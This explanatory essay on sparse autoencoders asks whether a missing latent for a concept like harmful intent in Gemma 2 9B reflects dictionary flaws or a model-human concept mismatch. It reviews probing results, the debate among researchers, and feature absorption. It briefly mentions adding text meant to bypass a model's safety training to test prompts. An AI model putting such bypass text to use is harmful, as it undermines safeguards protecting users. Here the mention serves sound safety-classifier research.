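# When a Sparse Autoencoder Lacks a Human Concept: Is the Dictionary or the Concept at Fault?

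## What it means for a concept to be missing, and two views of why

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, often thousands of numbers long, called an activation. Later layers can use only the information that reaches them through activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, therefore spend much of their effort finding out what activations contain.

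The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one of their main tools. It is a small second network that breaks an activation into a handful of active units out of thousands or millions, and people can name many of these units. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which argues for using SAEs for discovery, shows one unit that responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish text, and another that responds to speeches criticising Congress for doing nothing.

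Sometimes an SAE has no unit for a concept that people expect to find. The usual example is harmful intent in a user's request. A simple classifier detects it from the activations almost without error, but no single SAE unit does as well on the same activations. The SAE may be garbling something the model represents well, or we may be looking for the wrong concept because the model divides the world into different categories than we do.

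### More features than dimensions

SAEs exist because the individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. A feature here is a variable that the model itself represents and computes with. If each feature has its own direction in activation space, an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. Only *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but exponentially many can be almost at right angles, and a network can use these to store the extra features.

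Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Overlapping features interfere with each other, so reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number *h*, the first feature minus the second. A positive *h* means that the first feature is on, and a negative *h* means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on at once and cancel out. If each is on 1% of the time, independently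 of the other, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. The packing therefore works because the features are rare, but how much can be recovered depends on the decoder, so a poor score from a linear classifier does not show that a feature is absent.

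An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of values $z$, one for each unit, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each unit is a latent, each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the whole set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

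$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, $\Omega(z)$, penalizes activity among the latents, and λ sets its weight. In the L1 version, the penalty is the sum of the latents' values. The TopK version has no penalty term. Instead, the encoder keeps the *K* largest values for each activation and sets the others to zero.

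The penalty is used because text as a whole touches on an enormous number of concepts, while any one passage touches on few. This is an assumption about how models represent text, and nothing else in the loss steers the latents towards the model's features. The loss doesn't take into account how later layers use the activation or whether a latent matches a human category. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat good reconstruction and recovery of the right structure as separate results that each need their own evidence.

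The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error, and it can affect the model's behaviour substantially. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

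### When a probe finds what the dictionary does not

To say that a concept is missing from a dictionary, researchers need separate evidence that the model represents it, which they can get from a linear probe. They collect examples with and without the concept, record the model's activations, and fit a weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. They usually measure the probe's success by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts 0.5 and 0.1. It orders five of the six harmful–harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering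 gives 1.

A k-sparse probe is the same kind of classifier, but it uses only *k* of the SAE's latents. With *k* = 1, it measures how well the best single latent tracks the concept. In their 2025 work on harmful intent, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team picked the latents in two ways. They either took the latents whose average value differed most between positive and negative examples, or fitted a classifier under a penalty that drives most weights to zero and then refitted it on the latents with nonzero weights.

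A recall failure occurs when a probe detects a concept in a model's activations but no latent or small group of latents captures it cleanly in those same activations. If the probe also fails, the model may not carry the information at that layer, in which case the dictionary is not at fault.

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from lowest to highest. The first is that the activation contains some information about the feature, and the second is that a given class of decoder can read the feature's value accurately. The third is that the feature's actual direction has been recovered. The fourth is that reconstructions can replace activations without changing the model's behaviour. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the expected route, and the sixth is that an account of the feature predicts results it was never fitted to.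 A successful probe reaches the second level, so it shows that the concept can be decoded from the activations but not whether the model uses it.

Peng and colleagues also point out that an SAE's reconstruction carries less information about the text than the original activation, so a classifier that works from the SAE starts at a disadvantage. A small gap between the probe and the latents is therefore to be expected. A gap needs explaining when it is wide, or when closing it takes a great many latents.

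### Degrees of missing

"No latent captures it cleanly" can describe several different situations. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a vocabulary for them. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. Several latents together define the set of inputs on which all of them are active. Whether the dictionary has a concept then depends on how well the concept's set matches the set defined by one or more latents, and they define three strengths of agreement.

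Detection requires only that the latents' set covers the concept, apart from cases of zero probability. This condition is weak, since a latent that is active on everything detects every concept. Separation also requires that the set exclude every input in the data that lacks the concept. Approximation applies to the whole space of possible activations, and requires that the latents' set and the concept's set disagree only on a region with probability below a tolerance ε. Latents can separate a concept perfectly on one collection of text while their set still includes large regions that the collection never reached, so a detector built from them can fail on new kinds of input.

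They applied this approach to 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a deliberately simple set of concepts, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on 70% of the letter's tokens. That latent's set of tokens matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most sets were too broad. The set for *b* also included tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so the latent seems to represent something like "a *b* near the start". One rule for describing such a latent had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the full vocabulary. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards catching the right cases while penalising false alarms. A researcher who used only a narrow test set would have reported that the dictionary has the concept.

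Their theory also has a consequence for recall failures that is easy to overlook. A ReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary in activation space. A linear probe with a cut-off draws a boundary of exactly the same kind. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single latent can separate a concept if and only if the region spanned by its examples and the region spanned by everything else do not touch, which is, in essence, the condition for a perfect linear probe. It follows that where a linear probe succeeds almost completely, geometry is not what kept the concept out of a ReLU dictionary. A latent with the probe's own weights would have done the job, and training did not produce one. (TopK dictionaries are a little different, because there a latent can lose its place to competitors with larger values.)

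For other concepts, the obstacle is geometry. In one experiment with points on a plane, Zhang and colleagues surrounded a concept's cluster with others, so that no single straight line could separate it from them. In an SAE with nine latents active on average, the best single latent reached an F1 of 0.405 and a combination of seven reached 0.887. A second cluster lay at the edge, where one line was enough. Some of their SAEs had a latent that isolated it perfectly, but in the SAE with nine active latents, the best single latent scored 0.475 and a combination of three reached 0.996. Both concepts therefore looked similarly scattered across that SAE's dictionary, the first because of its geometry and the second because of how training had turned out. The experimenters could tell these causes apart because they had drawn the clusters themselves.

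### Two views

Smith and colleagues discuss the two leading explanations for their result. Perhaps the model does not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the SAE works as intended and the probe combines many other concepts. Or perhaps the model does represent it that way, and the SAE is bad at learning it.

The distortion view takes the second possibility as a general account and places the fault in the dictionary. On this view, the model has a feature that corresponds to the concept, but the SAE's objective misrepresents it. Training may scatter the feature over many narrow latents, leave part of it in the reconstruction error, or produce a general latent that does not activate when a more specific one already carries its information. Shi and colleagues list further assumptions behind the method that can fail in similar ways. For instance, an SAE gives each latent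 one straight direction, but some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. A dictionary can only cover such a feature with several latents, none of which corresponds to the whole feature.

On the mismatch view, no variable inside the model corresponds to the human concept. The model might track whether a request mentions weapons, whether it asks for instructions, whether it is framed as fiction, and many similar things, without combining them into a single variable for intent. A probe can still succeed, since a weighted sum of these features may closely follow the human label. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. The researcher Nick Cammarata has argued that this neuron, which seems to mix two concepts in human terms, detects a single shape that cats and cars have in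 common.

The low match that Zhang and colleagues found for letters shows that the SAE's dictionary divides tokens differently from people, since the sets they compare with the human ones come from the SAE's latents. They describe the result as a mismatch between human and model concepts, but it doesn't establish the mismatch view because it doesn't show whether Gemma's own computation also divides tokens differently from people. The distortion view holds that the dictionary's divisions can differ from those in the model's computation.

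Both views can be true, because one is about the dictionary and the other is about the concept. A model could have no feature for harmful intent, and its dictionary could also distort the narrower features the model does have. The answer may also vary from concept to concept.

The two views have opposite implications for finding what interpretability researchers call unexpected mechanisms, computations that nobody thought to look for. On the distortion view, a recall failure is a warning. We noticed the loss of harmful intent only because we had labels and could train a probe. We have no labels for a mechanism nobody has thought of, so the same kind of loss would go unnoticed. On the mismatch view, the failure is closer to good news. If the latents follow the model's own variables even where these differ from ours, an unfamiliar latent is a lead worth pursuing.

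Peng and colleagues are similarly optimistic, for a different reason. They observe that SAEs have mostly disappointed on tasks where the concept is given beforehand, but have done well on tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as identifying what makes readers click on a headline. By "unknown" concepts, however, they mean ones the researcher could not have specified in advance, which may be familiar ones such as surprise. Picking a familiar concept from a long list is weaker evidence than one would want that a dictionary reveals variables with no human name.

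### Causes that fit neither view

Some recall failures have more mundane causes. Sharkey and colleagues note that a useful concept usually lacks a small set of latents, and that nobody is sure why. Among possible explanations, they list the mismatch first, then two practical ones, and add that many more are plausible.

One possible explanation is that the SAE's training data was too narrow. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request, but SAEs trained on chat-formatted data did. An SAE is unlikely to learn a latent for something that rarely occurs in the activations it is trained on.

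The dictionary may also be too small. With too few latents, it cannot hold every feature, and rare ones are the most likely to be left out. Enlarging it may not fix this, though. Sharkey and colleagues point out that making dictionaries ever larger and sparser eventually leads to one latent for each data point, which reconstructs everything without explaining any of it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the same problem for a linguist who searches for a grammatical distinction and finds no latent for it. They leave four explanations open: the representation the researcher chose to examine, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data and the encoding procedure. A recall failure narrows the first, because the probe has already found the concept in the activations that the SAE decomposes. The encoding procedure can be at fault because an SAE's encoder computes all its latent values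 in a single quick pass, with the same weights for every input. A slower method would search for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions for each activation separately, and the encoder's result can be worse. A dictionary may therefore contain a suitable direction while the encoder fails to activate its latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that closing this gap brings the latent values closer to the best sparse combination, which need not be the one that matches the concept.

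These causes matter to the dispute because each can look like evidence for one of the two views. If a refusal latent appears once the training data includes chats, its earlier absence was not evidence that the model lacks the concept or that sparsity itself destroys it.

### Why the two scores cannot settle it

Two hypothetical language models could show the same recall failure for different reasons. The first computes a single variable for harmful intent, which later layers use to determine whether the model refuses, and its SAE splits that variable into thirty narrow latents. The second has only the thirty narrow variables, and its SAE recovers each of them faithfully. For both models, a probe does very well, the best single latent does poorly, and a k-sparse probe improves as *k* grows. The distortion view is true of the first model, and the mismatch view is true of the second.

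A list of the features each model really has would decide between the two views, but no such list exists for any language model. Smith and colleagues say this lack of a "ground truth" is why it is so unclear how well SAEs work, and they doubt whether a set of true concepts exists at all. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise find no agreed list of features for a model trained on natural language. Researchers who generate artificial data from their own dictionary can check an SAE's latents against it one by one, but they have only indirect tests for a real model.

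Part of the difficulty is that the word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. If a feature is any function of the input, then whatever a probe can read is a feature, and the mismatch view is false by definition. If a feature is a property that people can understand, then a model cannot have features that are foreign to us. They rejected this definition because a network that predicts protein structures might well rely on a chemical pattern that nobody yet understands. They tentatively settled on a third definition, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Under this definition, either view could be right, but whether harmful intent is a feature depends on a network that nobody has built.

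## The harmful-intent experiment and the argument over it

Smith and colleagues wanted to test SAEs without having to know a model's real features, so they looked for a practical task on which a good dictionary should help and compared a probe on SAE latents with a linear probe on the activations. The task was to recognise harmful intent out of distribution, meaning in prompts from sources or in formats absent from the training examples. A linear probe can put weight on every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that can use only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to do this, so the team expected it to hold up better on new prompts. It held up worse, and the result started an argument about whether the dictionary was to blame.

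### The task and the data

The experiment used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of an open Google model with nine billion parameters. The label "harmful" described what the user wanted, so a harmful request kept its label even when the model complied. The experiment therefore measured how well latents match a human category. It did not test whether they match the variables that determine Gemma's refusals.

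The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution prompts came from AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), an internal collection of chat data, and a benchmark of toxic-looking prompts that chat models often refuse by mistake. To make the task harder, the team added text meant to bypass the model's safety training to some harmful requests, and placed the harmful wording of others inside innocent requests. The out-of-distribution set used different kinds of alterations from the training set. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

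Probing worked most reliably at layer 20. The team generally got the best results by taking each value's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well. They suspect that Gemma gathers information about a prompt's harmfulness at that token.

SAEs helped clean the data before the main comparison began. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful example was an instruction, and only the Alpaca prompts included questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences. A linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts, so the cleaning improved the probe's performance on new prompts too, and the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

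### The results

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution, on prompts from sources not used in training. There, it scored the harmless prompt as more harmful in roughly one harmful–harmless pair in a thousand.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set, although the best ones from an improved SAE came close to the linear probe in some of the out-of-distribution tests. Probes with more latents, up to 50, did better. According to the study's summary, fitting the training set takes about 20 latents, but according to its results section, five or more leave only a small gap to the linear probe. The two figures may reflect different standards of fit. With enough latents, the k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on validation prompts, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the out-of-distribution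 set.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Such a probe isn't restricted to a few latents. If it has weights $w$, and latent $i$ has value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, then its score is

$$w\cdot\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

and every active latent can contribute. Any shortfall against a probe on the original activations must come, one way or another, from the reconstruction error. The table gives that shortfall for the original SAE and for one that the team trained further on chats.

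| | Training | Held out, same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Shortfall on the original SAE's reconstructions | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Shortfall after further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The original SAE's shortfall is about 27 times larger out of distribution than on held-out prompts from familiar sources. If the figures are in AUROC, like the study's other scores, a probe on the reconstructions misranks about one in twenty pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while a probe on the activations misranks one in a thousand.

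Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information, which is the natural reading, but the probe could also be responsible. The reconstructions of new prompts may still contain the information, while a probe trained on familiar prompts relies on a pattern that doesn't carry over to them. Training a probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because that probe could succeed only if the information was still there.

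The further training on chats tested one of the mundane causes of recall failure, unsuitable training data. The original SAE was trained on the chat model's activations on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without model replies. Training it further on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. This changed the dictionary but not Gemma, so about half the gap must have been due to the dictionary.

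Other changes to the training had little effect. Retraining SAEs from scratch on chats gave about the same result as further training. Adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data brought no significant improvement. The team also reset a share of the latents before the further training, in case the existing ones were all in use and could not adapt, but saw no clear difference. A lack of relevant examples or spare latents therefore doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap, though the team warn that their setup may have been too noisy to reveal modest effects.

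### What a near-perfect probe proves

The comparison assumes that the linear probe's success is evidence that the model's activations represent harmful intent. Other work partly supports this. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.9 for harmful intent across a wide range of layers, on both familiar data and held-out evaluations. Early layers already reach about 0.9, but they have done little to combine words into a judgement about what the user wants, so some of their signal probably comes from vocabulary.

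*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests whether such probes detect more than the words in a prompt. Its probes, trained on base models that had not had chat training, clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

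Keyword matching alone is unlikely to explain the result on Gemma, because Smith and colleagues included many innocent prompts with harmful wording. But AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above innocent ones, so a probe with a perfect score can still raise many false alarms if its cut-off comes from different data. *Linear Probes Transfer* found that cut-offs do not carry over between datasets. The score of 0.999 is good evidence that layer 20 holds enough information to sort prompts like these, but much weaker evidence that Gemma has one variable that means harmful intent.

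### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues had pictured harmful intent as a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. They expected a sparse probe to pick out those latents and ignore the rest. When it didn't, they considered four possible reasons.

The datasets' distinction between harmful and harmless requests may not follow from any simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary, with latents that correspond exactly to the concepts the model uses, would give a sparse probe too little information to separate the two kinds of request. This is essentially the mismatch view. Smith and colleagues add a milder version, in which harmful intent is a fuzzy category that depends on the labeller's values. They find this hard to reconcile with how well a linear probe generalises.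 Their objection is reasonable, because the training and test prompts came from different collections with different authors.

Alternatively, the picture could be right, but the SAE could have learned the basic concepts badly. The dictionary could also lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with the available latents. Both possibilities belong to the distortion view, broadly understood, although a missing direction may just mean that the dictionary is too small.

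The remaining explanation is that a dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as meaningful ones. If so, restricting a probe to a few latents doesn't make it more likely to use the right ones, which weakens the original reason for expecting sparse probes to win. The question-mark latent, for example, was a perfectly good latent, and for a while it was also one of the best predictors of harm.

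The team guesses that several of these explanations are true at once. Badly learned concepts or missing directions would mean that researchers are not yet good enough at training SAEs. If the problem is accidental patterns, the remedy would be to remove the latents that respond to them, although the team had already done much the same thing by cleaning the data. They use the word "fundamental" only for the first explanation, in which the dictionary works as intended but still doesn't isolate harmful intent.

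Their results partly support the fixable explanations. If the dictionary had no missing directions, its reconstructions should not show a shortfall of 0.048, and if it had learned every relevant concept cleanly, it should not have gained so much from further training. The mismatch explanation could still account for much of what remains, because none of these results shows that a better SAE would eventually produce a latent for harmful intent.

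### A defect for some, a merit for others

Smith and colleagues treat the mismatch explanation as the worst news for SAEs. This may seem odd, because on that explanation the dictionary is not at fault, and several commenters on the study count it in the method's favour.

They differ in what they want a dictionary for. Suppose a company wants to flag harmful requests before its model answers them. The company has already chosen its concept, so a dictionary that perfectly describes the model's own categories is of little use if none of them is the one it needs. Better training would not help, because an improved SAE would only follow the model's categories more closely. An investigator who wants to know why a model behaves strangely, however, needs to see those categories, and a dictionary made to fit human labels would hide them.

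A commenter on *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which summarises a comparison of SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 datasets, accepts both sides of this argument. The commenter grants that poor probing results matter little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovery, and that the results are compatible with dictionaries that faithfully capture the model's own categories. But in the commenter's view, SAEs would then still be much less useful for practical tasks, which the commenter had hoped they would help with.

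The two camps can therefore agree on the facts about Gemma but disagree about whether those facts are disappointing. They also disagree about how valuable discovery is. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who took part in the discussion, thinks perhaps only 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated.

### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

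Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, defended the experiment's relevance in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments. He wrote that people had hoped SAEs would find things nobody anticipated, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. The experiment was relevant to crispness and completeness. He would have been content if SAE probes had performed almost as well as the linear probe, but he thought a wide gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". He counts either explanation against SAEs because detecting harmful intent is an important task.

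Marks argued that the experiment tests a general hypothesis about classifiers, not crispness or completeness. The hypothesis is that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts from a sensible vocabulary, and it could be false without any fault in the SAE. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, he would not be surprised if sparse probes generalised no better than ordinary ones.

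For example, suppose a perfect dictionary has thirty latents that bear on harm, twenty common in the training prompts and ten rare. A k-sparse probe limited to twenty latents can fit those prompts almost perfectly by choosing the common ones. If the other ten are much more common in the new prompts, the probe will transfer poorly, as it did on Gemma, even though the dictionary is faultless. A linear probe on the activations can use information from all thirty, because it learns something about the rare ones from the few training examples that involve them.

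Marks's objection accounts for the k-sparse results but does less to explain the other two. If the dictionary were perfect, the reconstruction would equal the activation, so the shortfall in the table would be zero in every column, and further training could not have improved the dictionary. These two results therefore test the dictionary, whether or not the k-sparse probes do. Marks does not claim that Gemma's SAEs are perfect, and in the same exchange he agrees that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs.

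The results for single latents also fit Nanda's argument better than the k-sparse results do. If Gemma had a variable for harmful intent at layer 20, and the dictionary captured it perfectly, one latent would carry that variable and score about as well as the linear probe. Single latents mostly fell far short, so either Gemma has no such variable there or the dictionary didn't capture it perfectly. These are Nanda's two possibilities, and the experiment can't show which is correct.

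The choice of layer 20 also matters. Someone else raised a version of Marks's objection against the larger comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), and added that a model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not at the layer under study. A linear probe can make up for a poor choice of layer by combining many weakly related features, but a sparse probe can't. The reply was that this could favour ordinary probes, but probably not by much. Smith and colleagues chose layer 20 because probing was most reliable there, but harmful intent may have its simplest form at another layer.

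Marks also described an experiment that he would consider fair. People would inspect the latents and use their understanding of them to decide which ones a classifier may use or must ignore. This would use the one advantage latents have over the raw numbers in an activation, that people can often tell what a latent means. Smith and colleagues came close to this experiment when they found the question-mark latent, but they corrected the data instead of the probe, so the linear probe benefited too.

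### "Schmarmful" intent

Another commenter thought the test was unfair to SAEs because it starts from a human concept and looks for it in the model. The appeal of an SAE is that it learns without labels and so might find the concepts a model really uses. With clean labels, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a chosen concept, so an SAE probe starts at a disadvantage.

The commenter then imagined that the model's own feature was not harmful intent but "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. A sparse probe would find the schmarmful latent and do well with it, but there would be no reason to expect that probe to generalise better than a linear probe trained on the human labels. The schmarmful latent is still the one to study for anyone who wants to understand the model. The commenter compares this to a general whose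 foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. To predict what they will do, the general needs to understand their idea, even if the general would prefer them to have a different one.

This is a persuasive account of how a recall failure could be harmless, but the figure of 0.98 does not fit the results. Suppose harmful and schmarmful intent are both yes-or-no variables, half the prompts are harmful, and mismatches are equally common in both directions. A correlation of 0.98 then means that the two differ on 1% of prompts, so a latent that tracked schmarmful intent perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.99 for harmful intent. It would have fitted the training set almost as well as the linear probe. The single latents that Smith and colleagues tested did much worse than that.

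So either Gemma has no single variable that close to harmful intent, or it has one and the SAE did not capture it. The argument still holds if the correlation is much lower. At 0.8, for example, the two variables differ on a tenth of prompts and the latent's AUROC falls to 0.9. To reach 0.999, the linear probe must then combine the schmarmful variable with other features, and the same combination must also work on prompts from new sources. That is possible, but it makes the model's category much stranger than the commenter's example suggests.

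The commenter struggled to think of an experiment that would separate the two cases, but suggested a better prediction target than dataset labels. Researchers could test whether latents predict what the model will do, such as refuse after it has read part of a prompt. A schmarmful latent should do well on that test even where it doesn't match the human label.

### The model's own units, or clusters in a dataset

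Shortly after the DeepMind study, Anthropic published *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, which describes internal mechanisms in its Claude models, including how Claude plans the rhymes in a poem. One commenter tried to reconcile this apparent success for SAE-style methods with DeepMind's disappointment. The commenter suggested that SAEs do find the units a model computes with, but that those units fit human thinking less well than people would like. On this account, training had not pushed the model towards concepts that hold up out of distribution, so probes built on its units do not hold up either. The activations still contain enough information about harmful intent for a linear probe to detect it.

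This is the mismatch view as a general account of SAEs, and the commenter offered it as provisional. The commenter drew a weak prediction from the synthesis, which nobody in the discussion had checked, that where SAE probes fail to generalise, the model's own performance should drop too, or other features should take over. Others doubted the premise about training. One pointed out that a language model rarely sees the same text twice, so training should favour concepts that work on unfamiliar text.

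The improvement from training the SAE on chats is difficult to explain under the synthesis. If the original latents had been Gemma's own units, further training should not have moved them so much closer to the human concept, because Gemma did not change. One could answer that the original SAE had seen too few chats to learn the units that matter in them, and that the improved SAE got closer to the true ones. The mismatch view is compatible with this answer, but it then has to explain only the part of the gap that remains after training on good data.

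Alex Gibson replied that the fault lies in the dictionary. Some of what a model computes is discrete, such as Claude's choice of "rabbit" as its next rhyme, and a dictionary of rarely active latents suits that well. Other information concerns the general character of a passage, and Gibson thinks that models hold this as a continuous summary, formed by averaging over many tokens. Such a summary isn't made up of a few active units, so an SAE has to approximate it by sorting texts into groups and giving each group a latent. As the latents become sparser, the groups become finer. This is a form of feature splitting, in which one broad concept is spread over several narrower latents. The coarse groups may correspond to something in the model, but Gibson argues that the fine ones are products of the dataset. On this account, Gemma could have a direction for harmful intent while its SAE has only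 latents for parts of it, and those latents together would approximate the direction well on familiar text and badly elsewhere.

Gibson's account explains why single latents fail, why a moderate number of them fits the training set, and why that fit transfers poorly while the linear probe's does not. It also fits the reconstruction figures better than the synthesis does. A patchwork of groups should approximate a continuous summary closely on the kinds of text that shaped it and less closely on others, and the shortfall was 0.0018 on familiar sources and 0.048 on new ones. The team's guess that Gemma gathers information about the whole prompt at the closing marker is compatible with such a summary, but equally compatible with a single yes-or-no variable.

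The uncertainty about *k* matters most here. The groups can reasonably be described as many and small if it takes twenty latents to piece harmful intent together, but if five are nearly enough, the groups are fairly broad and might be real features such as danger or violence, much as Smith and colleagues first expected. Missing directions would also produce a larger shortfall on new prompts, even if the model had no continuous summary. Gibson fitted the explanation to results already known, and it depends on a claim about how language models store context that the experiment did not test.

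Another commenter, replying to the exchange Marks had copied over, described SAEs as one more method of unsupervised learning. The commenter said that, like clustering, they often divide data in ways their users would not have chosen and leave odd gaps that people must correct by hand. Marks agreed with most of this and was happy to think of SAEs as fancy clustering whose clusters are loosely linked to the model's internal mechanisms. On that description, a latent need not match either a human concept or a feature of the model. Where the link is weak, an unfamiliar latent might reflect only the text the SAE learned from, rather than a mechanism in the network.

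## How a sparsity penalty can lose a concept the model has

Nobody has a list of Gemma's real features, but in a small artificial example we can choose the features ourselves and work out which dictionary has the lowest training loss. Sometimes a dictionary that gets one of the features wrong has a lower loss than the correct one.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower loss

Suppose a model has one feature for tokens that start with *s* and another for the word "short". Their directions, $p$ and $c$, are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has the value 1 when active. The letter feature is active on 10% of tokens and the word feature on 1%. Since "short" starts with *s*, the letter feature is active whenever the word feature is. The activation is therefore $p$ on 9% of tokens, $p + c$ on 1%, and zero on the rest.

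A faithful dictionary has one latent along $p$ and one along $c$. It rebuilds every activation exactly and uses an average of 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11 active latents per token. An unfaithful dictionary replaces the latent along $c$ with one along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two features. On "short", this latent rebuilds the whole activation with a value of √2, and the latent along $p$ is inactive. The average number of active latents falls to 0.10, and the L1 penalty falls from 0.11 to 0.09 + 0.01 × √2, or about 0.104. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the unfaithful one has the lower loss for any positive penalty weight.

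This is feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, introduced the term and proved that training has a smooth path to it. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for the faithful dictionary to 1 for the full effect. The letter latent has encoder weights $p - \delta c$, so at δ = 1 the two parts cancel on "short" and the latent is silent. The word latent has the direction $c + \delta p$. The reconstruction is exact at every δ, and the average L1 penalty is

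$$\Pr(p \text{ alone}) + (2-\delta)\,\Pr(p \text{ and } c)$$

Every small step towards absorption lowers this, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. (The proof lets the word latent's direction grow longer than 1, which brings the penalty in the example down to 0.10. With the length fixed at 1, it still falls all the way, to 0.104.)

The letter latent is now active on 90% of the tokens that start with *s*, so its recall is 90%. In a wide dictionary, other common words can also have their own latents, and each of those latents can absorb another share of these tokens. The table assumes that each such word makes up 1% of tokens.

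| Words with an absorbing latent | Letter latent's recall | Letter latent's AUROC | Active latents per token, faithful dictionary | Active latents per token, absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

A linear probe along $p$ would have an AUROC of 1 in every row. As the dictionary covers more words, the absorbing version reduces the sparsity penalty by more, and its letter latent has lower recall. By the last row, a k-sparse probe needs ten latents to recover a concept that the model represents in one direction. This recall failure occurs even though the example meets all the assumptions behind SAEs, with features that are linear, rare and orthogonal.

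Absorption adds nothing to the reconstruction error here. It could help explain why single latents did so poorly on harmful intent, but it can't by itself explain why a probe on the SAE's reconstructions did worse than a probe on the activations.

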